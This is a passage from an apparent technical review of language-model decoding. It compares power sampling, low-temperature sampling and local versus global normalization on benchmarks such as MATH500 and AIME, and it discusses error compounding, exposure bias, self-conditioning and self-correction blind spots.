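The most common test is MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Whole-sequence sampling uses a power of 4, and low-temperature sampling uses a temperature of 0.25. The last column gives results for the same models after they were trained on other problems from the same collection using GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

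| Model | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du | Ji and colleagues | Azizi and colleagues | GRPO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 78.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | not tested | 51.4 | 40.6 |

Karan and Du emphasize that power sampling nearly matches reinforcement learning without any training. The relevant comparison for the role of normalization is with low-temperature sampling, over which power sampling gains less. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling adds 25.2 points to plain sampling, but low-temperature sampling alone adds 19.4 of them. For Qwen2.5-7B it adds 13.0 of 20.8 points, and for Phi-3.5-mini 7.8 of 10.8. Most of the improvement comes from sharpening itself, and moving the normalization from single tokens to whole texts adds 3 to 8 points.

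The results on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks, are harder to interpret. Karan and Du report that Phi-3.5-mini solved 21.3% of the tasks with plain sampling, 58.5% with low-temperature sampling and 73.2% with their method, power sampling. Azizi and colleagues ran the same three methods on the same model and got 51.8%, 65.9% and 62.8%. Power sampling did worse than low-temperature sampling in their tests, and plain sampling solved more than twice as many tasks as Karan and Du had reported. Differences in prompts or grading probably explain much of this, so the gap between the sampling methods is weak evidence about normalization.

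Karan and Du's power sampling scored 1.5 to 7.1 percentage points higher than low-temperature sampling on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A difference of 1.5 points amounts to three questions.

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. On MATH500, Azizi and colleagues found that Karan and Du's method took 16 to 28 times as long as plain sampling, and that their own took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long. Ji and colleagues reduced the average time per problem for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes.

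### Whether the samplers reach their target

These scores support whole-text sharpening only if the programs sample from the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that they do not. The log-probabilities of two long drafts often differ by tens of units, and the power multiplies that difference. At a power of 4, Karan and Du's program therefore accepts almost any rewrite that raises the probability and rejects almost any that lowers it, so it gets stuck on a probable text.

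The parallel drafts have a related problem. In a run with 64 drafts, Talwar and colleagues found that the weight shifted onto the equivalent of about eight within 64 tokens. By the end, all 64 drafts descended from six distinct beginnings, so the final answer came from a handful of nearly identical texts.

To find out whether the exact weights matter, Talwar and colleagues replaced them with a crude rule. Their program writes 16 low-temperature drafts and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. On MATH500, this scored 70.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for the method of Azizi and colleagues, and the two tied at 76.9% with the version trained to follow instructions. But on GPQA, the crude rule scored below low-temperature sampling with all three models tested. Simple selection can therefore account for the gains in mathematics, but it is not a full substitute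 for the exact weights elsewhere.

Talwar and colleagues also tried to reach the power distribution by training. They rewarded a model for writing texts to which its original version assigned high probability, with the usual penalty for diverging from that version. If the reward and penalty are weighted suitably, the optimum is exactly the power distribution, although the trained model still normalizes locally.

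With the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, this method scored highest of those tested, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% for low-temperature sampling. With Phi-3.5-mini, it scored 43.6% on MATH500, between low-temperature sampling (41.7%) and the parallel drafts (46.6%). Training failed with the original Qwen2.5-7B, which began giving answers that were far too short, so the paper reports no score for it.

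The collapse has the same cause as the empty translations found by exact search, and sharpening makes it worse by enlarging the advantage of short texts. Karan and Du's power-sampled answers, however, were longer than their plain samples, averaging 679 tokens compared with 600. Talwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the approximate samplers never reaching the power distribution. If they are right, the good benchmark scores depend partly on the failure to normalize globally.

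### Harder problems and a few decisive tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on harder problems, the 120 from the 2022 to 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. (They are a different group from the one that studied snowballing.) They allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no reinforcement learning.

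| Problems | Greedy decoding | Standard sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.11% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

On AIME 2025, power sampling beat standard sampling by ten correct answers in 240 attempts, but greedy decoding did about as well. Power sampling brought no gain on the three earlier competitions. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored below both other methods on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Standard sampling in this study already used a temperature of 0.6, so the baseline was sharper than Karan and Du's plain sampling. This makes the missing gain less surprising, since much of the improvement on MATH500 came from local sharpening.

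Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. The formula predicts this repetition, because a model that has begun to repeat itself is nearly certain of each next token, so $z_t$ stays close to 1. The study does not show whether an exact sampler would fail too. It used Karan and Du's 16 blocks and ten attempts per block, but its limit of 8,192 tokens made each block more than twice as long, and Karan and Du note that longer blocks need more attempts.

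Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to raise the model's accuracy on the 120 problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then ran the original and trained models side by side on the same text. Where the models' most probable next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else it sampled from the original model. Their main finding was that this raised accuracy to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training, although the trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

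Part of this gain came from the first word. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the original model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.23%. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. When the program still began with "Alright" but used the original model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, accuracy was only 14.74%. The choice of inserted tokens therefore mattered, since making the original model less random at those points recovered little of the gain.

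The trained model's choices were also hard to imitate with rules. It often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the original model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places reduced its accuracy to 4.48%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary wording changes.

These results bear on the causes of early commitment in two ways. First, they confirm that a few tokens can redirect everything that follows. The original model still wrote 96% of the text, yet nearly twice as many problems were solved and the average answer grew from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens. Second, the improvement needed no change in normalization, since most of it came from different scores at a small number of positions.

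### Probable texts and popular answers

A majority vote, also known as self-consistency, draws several complete solutions and returns the most frequent final answer. With enough plain samples, this is the answer with the highest total probability across all the texts that reach it, whereas power sampling favours an answer that has one very probable text behind it. The vote would return "No" for both 9677 and 9477, which is wrong for the first number and right for the second.

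Ji and colleagues compared power sampling with voting over 16 samples on MATH500. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, voting scored 78.9% and power sampling scored 75.8%. With Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling scored higher, at 70.8% to 67.0%, and with DeepSeek-Math-7B the two were almost level. Neither favoring the most probable texts nor choosing the answer with the highest total probability is reliably more accurate.

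Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, combined the two methods and found a real counterpart to the 9477 example. They drew eight plain samples for each problem and compared an ordinary vote with one that weighted each sample as a power of 4 would. They tested three models on three sets of problems, in programming, mathematics and physics, and the weighted vote scored lower in seven of the nine combinations. The largest drop was for Nemotron-4B on mathematics olympiad problems, from 34.1% to 15.7%.

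In one combination that they analysed closely, sharpening raised the average weight on correct solutions from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer's average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 13.2 points to −7.2. Sharpening moved weight to correct solutions overall, but it moved even more to the strongest wrong answer.

The sharpened vote probably comes close to just picking the most probable of the eight samples, because with a power of 4 and solutions thousands of tokens long, that sample will usually hold nearly all the weight. Much of the loss may therefore come from giving up the benefit of voting. The weighted vote still beat a single random sample in seven of the nine combinations. The exceptions were Nemotron-4B on mathematics and physics, where it did worse than a single sample, so the most probable text was a worse choice than a random one.

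These power-sampling studies scored final answers, or whether a program passed its tests. Karan and Du also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo judges how helpful an answer is, but its preference does not measure truth. None of the studies counted the false statements inside the solutions or asked the models for separate verdicts on them. A direct test would run the questions about primes and senators with both kinds of sharpening and compare how often each leads to snowballing. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the leading systems.

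### Discarding unlikely tokens

Top-k and nucleus sampling remove improbable tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a program keeps the three most probable tokens at each step of the 9677 example. It keeps both "Yes" and "No" at the first step, but only three of the six false factorizations after "No". Ordinary top-k sampling rescales those three to a total of 1, so "No" keeps its probability of 60%. Under global rescaling, "Yes" has a weight of 0.4 and "No" has a weight of $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$, so the probability of "No" falls to 43%.

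In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared the local and global versions of top-k and nucleus sampling, with eight settings for each. They used four Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They approximated the global version with a simpler form of Metropolis-Hastings that draws 500 complete texts with the local method and moves from one to the next according to an acceptance rule. The models generated texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt.

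The global version did worse in most settings. The main measure was MAUVE, which estimates how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, in this case web pages. Local normalization also produced longer and less repetitive text. Gareev and colleagues conclude that the distortion from local normalization is part of why these methods work well.

The reason is visible in a formula like the one for power sampling. If $m_t$ is the share of probability that survives truncation at step $t$, then

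$$p_{\text{global}}(y) \propto p_{\text{local}}(y) \prod_t m_t$$

The global version thus penalizes a text each time truncation removes a lot of probability, which happens where many different words could come next. It favours short texts and predictable ones. Human writing regularly includes points where many words could come next, so a method that avoids them will produce text that resembles it less.

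Gareev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two distributions can grow in proportion to the length of the text, but cannot exceed a limit set by the smallest share of probability that the method keeps. For nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, the limit on the KL divergence is about 0.1 per token, or 54 over 512 tokens. Real gaps may be far smaller than this worst case. If they are large, 500 draws would be too few to reach the global distribution, and the experiment would have tested only a rough version of it. Either way, the experiment measured style and variety, so false claims would not have lowered a fluent text's score.

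### Forcing a format one token at a time

Enforcing a format token by token skewed the output in the example with three binary digits. It can also make a model more likely to assert something false.

Suppose the required format allows the "Yes" text about 9677 but only one of the six false factorizations. The model gives these two valid texts probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, so sampling between them in proportion to those probabilities would produce "No" 20% of the time. A program that enforces the format token by token allows "No" as a first word and leaves its probability at 60%. After "No", it removes five of the six factorizations and raises the probability of the remaining one from 1/6 to 1. The false answer is therefore three times as likely under local enforcement as under sampling of whole valid texts, although the model's scores are the same in both cases.

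This is label bias caused by the decoding. The correction weights each candidate token by the chance that the model, generating without constraints, would go on to complete a valid text. That chance is 1 after "Yes" and 1/6 after "No", so the weighting restores the ratio of 0.4 to 0.1.

The direction of the error depends on the format. If the format allowed all six factorizations but excluded most wordings of the true answer, local enforcement would make the true answer too probable. Some formats exclude the true answer entirely. If a form requires two factors for every number, every valid entry for 9677 is false, and global normalization would only give those false entries the right relative probabilities.

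The order of the fields matters for a different reason. GPT-4 produced its false factorizations after giving a verdict first, and a form that asks for the verdict before the explanation recreates that condition, regardless of how the program rescales probabilities.

A simple way to get the proportions exactly right is to let the model write freely, check each complete answer and discard those that break the format. In the 9677 example, this would discard half of the answers, and 20% of the rest would say "No". If the model followed the format only once in 10,000 attempts, the program would need about 10,000 complete answers to get a usable one.

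## Whether errors multiply as a text gets longer

Discarding bad answers and trying again works only while good answers are common. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that the probability of an autoregressive model's answer being correct falls exponentially with the answer's length. If he is right, a model could fail at long texts even if it had no tendency to generate support for its mistakes, because a single wrong token anywhere would make the whole answer wrong.

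### The formula

LeCun's post on the argument, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, defines $e$ as the probability that a generated token leaves the tree of correct answers. If every token carries the same risk and there is no way back, a text of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

| Error rate per token | Length at which success falls to 50% | Success at 100 tokens | Success at 1,000 tokens |
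|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 tokens | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 693 tokens | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 tokens | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The post adds that training can lower $e$ but cannot eliminate the problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) interpret the same formula more optimistically. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a short test, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

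In an interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". The argument can do without it. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ leaves the tree, given that no earlier token has. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-e_t)$$

holds exactly, whether or not the errors are independent. Success still falls to zero if $e_t$ stays above some fixed level. It does not if $e_t$ shrinks fast enough. A model that risked a 1% error on each of its first 100 tokens and none afterwards would be right 36.6% of the time at any greater length.

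An average error rate can also mislead. Suppose a model never errs on half of its questions and errs on 2% of tokens in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, so the simple formula gives a success rate of 0.7% at 500 tokens, but the model gets half of the questions right.

The forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a version of the argument in which $e_t$ rises. The commenter Razied argues that a model predicts well only after text like its training data, and that each token it samples moves the prefix slightly away from such text. In a chess commentary, for example, the model may write that a queen has been captured when it has not, and then continue as if that were true. On this view, preventing the drift would take an enormous collection of model mistakes followed by corrections. Razied was describing models trained only by imitation, so the objection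 is weaker for models also trained with reinforcement learning.

Razied also gives a derivation in which a model's texts, as they get longer, become exponentially less probable than human texts under the distribution of human text. The post's author replies that long sequences from almost any two different sources diverge this way, and that what matters is whether the text makes sense. The derivation also does not hold for every model. A model that always writes heads for the coin that lands heads 51% of the time is wrong about the coin at every step, yet its text is more probable than a typical series of real tosses.

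### What recovery changes

Whether a mistake is final depends partly on what counts as a correct answer. If the answer about 9677 must open with the right verdict, "No" puts it permanently outside the tree of correct answers. But an answer that starts with "No" and later says "in fact, it is prime" is still in the tree if answers may correct themselves.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the formula's assumptions as constant, independent and unrecoverable errors, and suggests an alternative in which a model can return to the right track. Suppose it leaves the track with probability $e$ at each step and, once off it, returns with probability $r$ at each step. The share of runs on track, $a_t$, then follows

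$$a_{t+1} = (1-e)\,a_t + r\,(1-a_t)$$

and settles at $r/(e+r)$. With an error rate of 0.01 and a recovery rate of 0.1, that is about 91%, and the share is within one percentage point of this level after 20 steps. With a recovery rate of 0.01 it settles at 50%, and with 0.001 at 9%. Only with no recovery at all does it fall to zero.

The 91% is the chance that the text is on track at a given step. The chance that it has never gone off track is still $(1-e)^n$, or 0.004% after 1,000 steps. The 91% is the relevant figure for a calculation that ends in one number. In a biography, every false sentence stays on the page, so about 9% of the text would be off track.

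Errors can also differ in size. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) derives three regimes for a simplified transformer, in which errors stay bounded, accumulate or grow exponentially, depending on the length of the reasoning examples in training and the length of the context. For illustration, suppose each step multiplies the existing error by $\lambda$ and adds one new unit. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the error never exceeds 10 units. After 100 steps, it reaches 100 units with $\lambda = 1$ and about 138,000 with $\lambda = 1.1$.

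Some recent work still assumes that models cannot recover from errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a measure of distance under which later tokens never undo an earlier error, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself. A model cannot erase a token, but it can write that the token was wrong. A 2023 reply to Razied pointed out that models that reason in writing sometimes estimate a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up.

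How often models recover from a mistake seems to depend on where it occurs. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found that models rarely recovered once they had given a wrong first answer to an arithmetic procedure. Counting correct answers that appeared later in the output barely changed the average accuracy. That comparison would not capture mistakes that models corrected during their reasoning, before giving any answer.

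Miranda proposes an experiment to see which model of errors fits better, but reports no measurements. In the post on energy-based models, Miranda suggests that the leading companies have used more data and computation to lower the error rate until the usable length exceeds what people need. Miranda's evidence is that a person had to supervise nearly every step in 2022, while long unsupervised runs are routine in 2026. A higher rate of recovery from errors would also explain this change, and the length of the runs alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

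A reliable checker makes the biggest difference to whether errors multiply. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. Without a checker, about one complete attempt in 23,000 succeeds, so getting a correct one takes about 23 million steps on average. If a program rejects each bad step at once and the model retries it, the expected total is 1,010 steps. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies it as correct.

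### A few decisive tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to treating all tokens alike. Many tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and from what the text has already established. They therefore use two error rates, one for $k$ key tokens and one for the rest:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If a 1,000-token text has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are never wrong, the text has a 40% chance of containing no errors. If every token had a 1% chance of error, that figure would be 0.004%.

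How success changes with text length $n$ depends on how the number of key decisions, $k$, grows. If $k$ grows with the logarithm of $n$, success falls as a power of $n$. If $k$ grows with the square root of $n$, success falls faster than a power of $n$ but slower than exponentially. If $k$ stops growing, success levels off, provided the error rate on the other tokens approaches zero quickly enough.

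There is measured evidence that key tokens are few, but the slow growth of $k$ is a hypothesis. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context, and other work in which changing 5% to 10% of tokens could flip a model's decision. If key tokens were always 9% of a text, $k$ would grow in proportion to $n$, and the decay would still be exponential, though about eleven times slower. An error in a token that depends on distant context also doesn't necessarily ruin the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one test, and that they argue for their curves from supporting evidence.

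They also expect errors to cluster, because a mistake on a key token leads the model to choose later tokens that are consistent with it. This fits the mathematics experiments in which replacing a few tokens redirected whole solutions, although those experiments did not measure how the number of decisive tokens grows with length.

### Why the formula is not about normalization

LeCun's formula contains no softmax. It applies equally to a clerk who copies a long number, gets one digit in a hundred wrong, and never checks the copy. It also applies to a globally normalized model, since exact sampling from such a model and from its locally normalized counterpart leaves the tree of correct answers equally often. Miranda calls error compounding and normalization "independent claims" and says that confusing them is the most common mistake in discussions of energy-based models.

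LeCun recommends energy-based models, but the design he describes in the interview changes more than how probabilities are normalized. The system would search among abstract representations of an answer for one with low energy, and a simple autoregressive decoder would still turn the result into words one token at a time. Such a system could spend more computation on hard questions and revise its plan before writing anything. If it made fewer errors, these abilities would probably be the reason.

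### Exposure bias in 2019 and 2022

Researchers tried to measure this kind of decline before chatbots were widely used. They called it exposure bias, the loss of quality when a model trained on correct prefixes has to continue its own imperfect ones. Two of the main studies reached opposite conclusions.

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles. They gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more from either the real article or the model itself. The model then wrote another 20 tokens. If errors accumulated, this new passage should be worse after the model's own text than after the article's, and the difference should grow as the preceding text got longer.

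The gap was about 1% or less on the automatic measures of quality and diversity, and it did not widen. Human raters, scoring from 0 to 5, gave the new passages 3.74 after 20 tokens of real text and 3.72 after 20 tokens of the model's text. With 60 tokens, the scores were 3.61 and 3.59. Ratings of how well the passage fit its context differed by about 3%, again without a clear trend.

He and colleagues also shuffled the words of the real prefix. This did more harm, but the harm faded as the model went on writing, an effect they call self-recovery.

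Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found that errors accumulate. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages, up to a total of 512 tokens each. As a stand-in for the true distribution, they used a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia. They computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at every step and added these up. They then compared the sum with a baseline, the sum expected if the average divergence were the same as on real text. The excess, as a percentage of that baseline, grew roughly in proportion to the length, so the total grew faster than the length.

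| Decoding method | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Beam search, five beams | 70% |
| Greedy | 61% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.94 | 49% |
| Plain sampling | 39% |
| Top-k sampling, 100 tokens | 35% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% |

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of total error as nearly quadratic. In their theory's worst case, a text of 500 tokens accumulates 500 times as much error as it would without compounding. The observed totals were at most 1.7 times what they would have been without compounding, so the quadratic part was small.

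Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things. The main test in He and colleagues' study measures whether a new passage looks like Wikipedia in general. In one of their samples, about Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam, the model, continuing its own prefix, writes that Headlam was chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and flew Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. An invention like this can score well if its phrases resemble those of real articles.

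He and colleagues' second test compares next-word probabilities, as Arora and colleagues' does, and showed a gap of only 1% to 3%. But it used measures of distance that have a fixed maximum. KL divergence has no maximum, so a few tokens on which the models disagree strongly can dominate its sum. The texts were also much shorter. If the excess under plain sampling grows in proportion to length and reaches 39% at 512 tokens, it would be only about 5% at 60 tokens, close to He and colleagues' result.

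The later study's stand-in for the truth received its extra training on text written by people, so its predictions may not be a good standard after GPT-2's repetitive or incoherent text. The decoding method clearly mattered, since the same model accumulated almost three times as much excess error with beam search as at a temperature of 1.2. Neither study checked whether the statements in the texts were true.

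### Running sums with errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is easy and has one right answer. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to integers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with only the new total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

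The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Even with a constant error rate, the share of completely correct runs would decline in this way. To test whether the error rate itself rose, Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn on its own, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This accuracy also fell, so the models were getting worse at the individual additions.

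The two likely reasons were the growing length of the conversation and the earlier errors in it. Sinha and colleagues separated them by keeping the length of the history fixed while replacing the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the history was entirely correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy. Larger models did better, and three very large ones, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

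They suggest that the effect is a byproduct of a useful ability. Models learn how to do a task from examples in the prompt, and a history full of wrong totals gives them examples of doing it wrong. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula for such feedback. If each earlier error adds a fixed amount $c$ to the later error rate, a starting rate $\bar q$ grows to about $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$ at step $t$. With $\bar q = 0.01$ and $c = 0.02$, the rate rises from 1% to 7% over 100 steps, and the expected number of errors is about three, compared with one without feedback. The paper does not fit these parameters to data, and the formula works only while the predicted rates stay well below 100%.

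The effect disappeared when Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before each reply. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get tasks right instead of continuing a pattern. Another is that they worked out each turn afresh. The history did not include their earlier reasoning, and Sinha and colleagues saw no references to earlier answers in the new reasoning.

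Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and neither did telling models to check their previous total. Showing Gemma3-12B only the most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only for tasks where the older turns don't matter.

This is strong evidence against local normalization as the cause of self-conditioning. The Qwen3 models use a softmax at every token whether or not they reason first, so the softmax cannot explain why the effect vanishes when they reason first. The result fits a tendency to continue consistently with the prefix, which training or additional computation can overcome.

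Earlier mistakes also lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), accuracy fell by between 10% and 42% after one earlier mistake in the conversation, and by between 24% and 62% after five. On a set of difficult science questions, more than three quarters of the wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context. Part of the drop therefore came from copying. A model can't copy in the same way when keeping a running sum, because the correct total keeps changing.

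It is less certain how much self-conditioning matters for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent tests and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, depending on the test. They looked only at failed runs, so this does not show that the earlier errors caused the later ones. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) adds that the original experiments had no environment. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, removing the mistake from its history does not restore the file and may hide the problem from the agent.

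### A counter that irrelevant text can break

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) followed up on the running-sum experiments with a task that scores several abilities separately. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, received 400 short records one at a time. For each, it had to number the record, copy its code and add two integers. If the code had appeared before, it had to flag a duplicate instead. The model's replies stayed in the history.

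The model numbered the records without error in all 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps. Its error rate in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Much of this increase was because the task had become harder. Some duplicates now referred to records 150 or 300 steps back, and the model had more old codes to confuse with new ones. The miss rate did not rise for duplicates only 5 or 40 steps apart.

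The error rate also rose with length when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, though this left just eight errors on the main machine. So an error rate that rises with length is not by itself a sign of self-conditioning.

Inserting a block of irrelevant text before each record broke the numbering in all 20 runs, and the wrong numbers usually persisted. When Serval planted a number that was too high by 10, the model continued from it in every run. Each of those later steps would be correct by the standard of the running-sum experiments, since the model had properly added 1 to its previous number, but is wrong by the standard of LeCun's formula. The model's instructions were to keep count, so continuing from the last number was also a reasonable way to follow them.

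A short statement of the correct count before each message prevented the numbering failures. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, numbering failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. Neutral text of the same length did not help. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but in four of those the count later became wrong again.

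The reminder came from a program that already had the right answer, and Serval tested one family of small models on one artificial task. Still, the result shows a model recovering with outside help when its own history contained only the wrong number to continue from.

### How long a task models can complete

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could carry out in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The last column converts these counts into an error rate per step, assuming that the rate is constant and errors are independent.

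| Model, reasoning before it answers | Steps | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six steps. This points to the limited computation available for each token. Accumulated errors in a long reply cannot explain the limit, because the models wrote almost nothing before the answer.

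Nobody appears to have published counts on this test for the models of late 2026, but other tests still show a decline with length. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, average accuracy was about 43% lower at 95 steps than at five. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), published in October, tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on writing code for working 3D scenes. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. It lost much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Longer scenes are also harder in other ways, so these scores do not isolate accumulated error. They show that the loss with length depends on the system around a model as well as the model.

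## Mistakes placed in a model's own text, and training to revise them

When Serval planted a wrong number in a model's replies, the model kept counting from it in every run. Researchers who plant an error, rather than wait for one, can also put the same error somewhere else and compare the results. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, wrote identical errors into a model's own answer and into the user's message, a comparison that the snowballing experiments lacked.

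### The same error from the model and from the user

In Tsui's simplest example, a model was asked what 1 + 1 is. When its own answer already began with "The answer is 3" and it had to continue from there, the example model stopped without adding anything. It replied that the answer is 2 when the same sentence came at the end of the user's message instead.

The benchmark has three sets of questions. SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 math word problems with worked solutions, and GPT-4.1 inserted into each solution a mistake that leads to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC has 448 math problems whose solutions contain mistakes that language models made on their own.

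Tsui counts how often a model reaches the right final answer in each version and defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A model that does equally well in both versions has a blind spot of zero, and one that corrects only the user's errors has a blind spot of 100%. Across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy in both versions and in a third, in which Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's answer.

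| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's answer | Error in the model's answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Most commercial models do not let users write the start of an answer, but Tsui could test two from Anthropic. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

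The two versions differ in who appears to have made the error and in whether the model has to write more. The model has to reply when the error is in the user's message, but it can stop when the error is in its own answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these factors, so part of the blind spot may be a tendency to stop once an answer looks complete. That would help explain why Claude Sonnet 4 had its largest blind spot on the trivial questions (57%, against 33% and 34% on the other two sets).

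When the error was in their own answers, Qwen3-14B got 0.4% of the trivial questions right and Llama 4 Scout got 97.6%. Local normalization cannot explain such differences between models, since all 14 use it. Greedy decoding is not the main reason for the errors, because accuracy changed little when Tsui raised the temperature from 0 to 0.6. Qwen3-14B's average accuracy on errors in its own answer rose from 11.7% to 84.3% when its reasoning mode, which uses the same parameters, was turned on.

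### One added word

Adding "Wait" to the prefix reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. These gains required no additional training and no change to the softmax. The models already had the knowledge to solve most of these problems.

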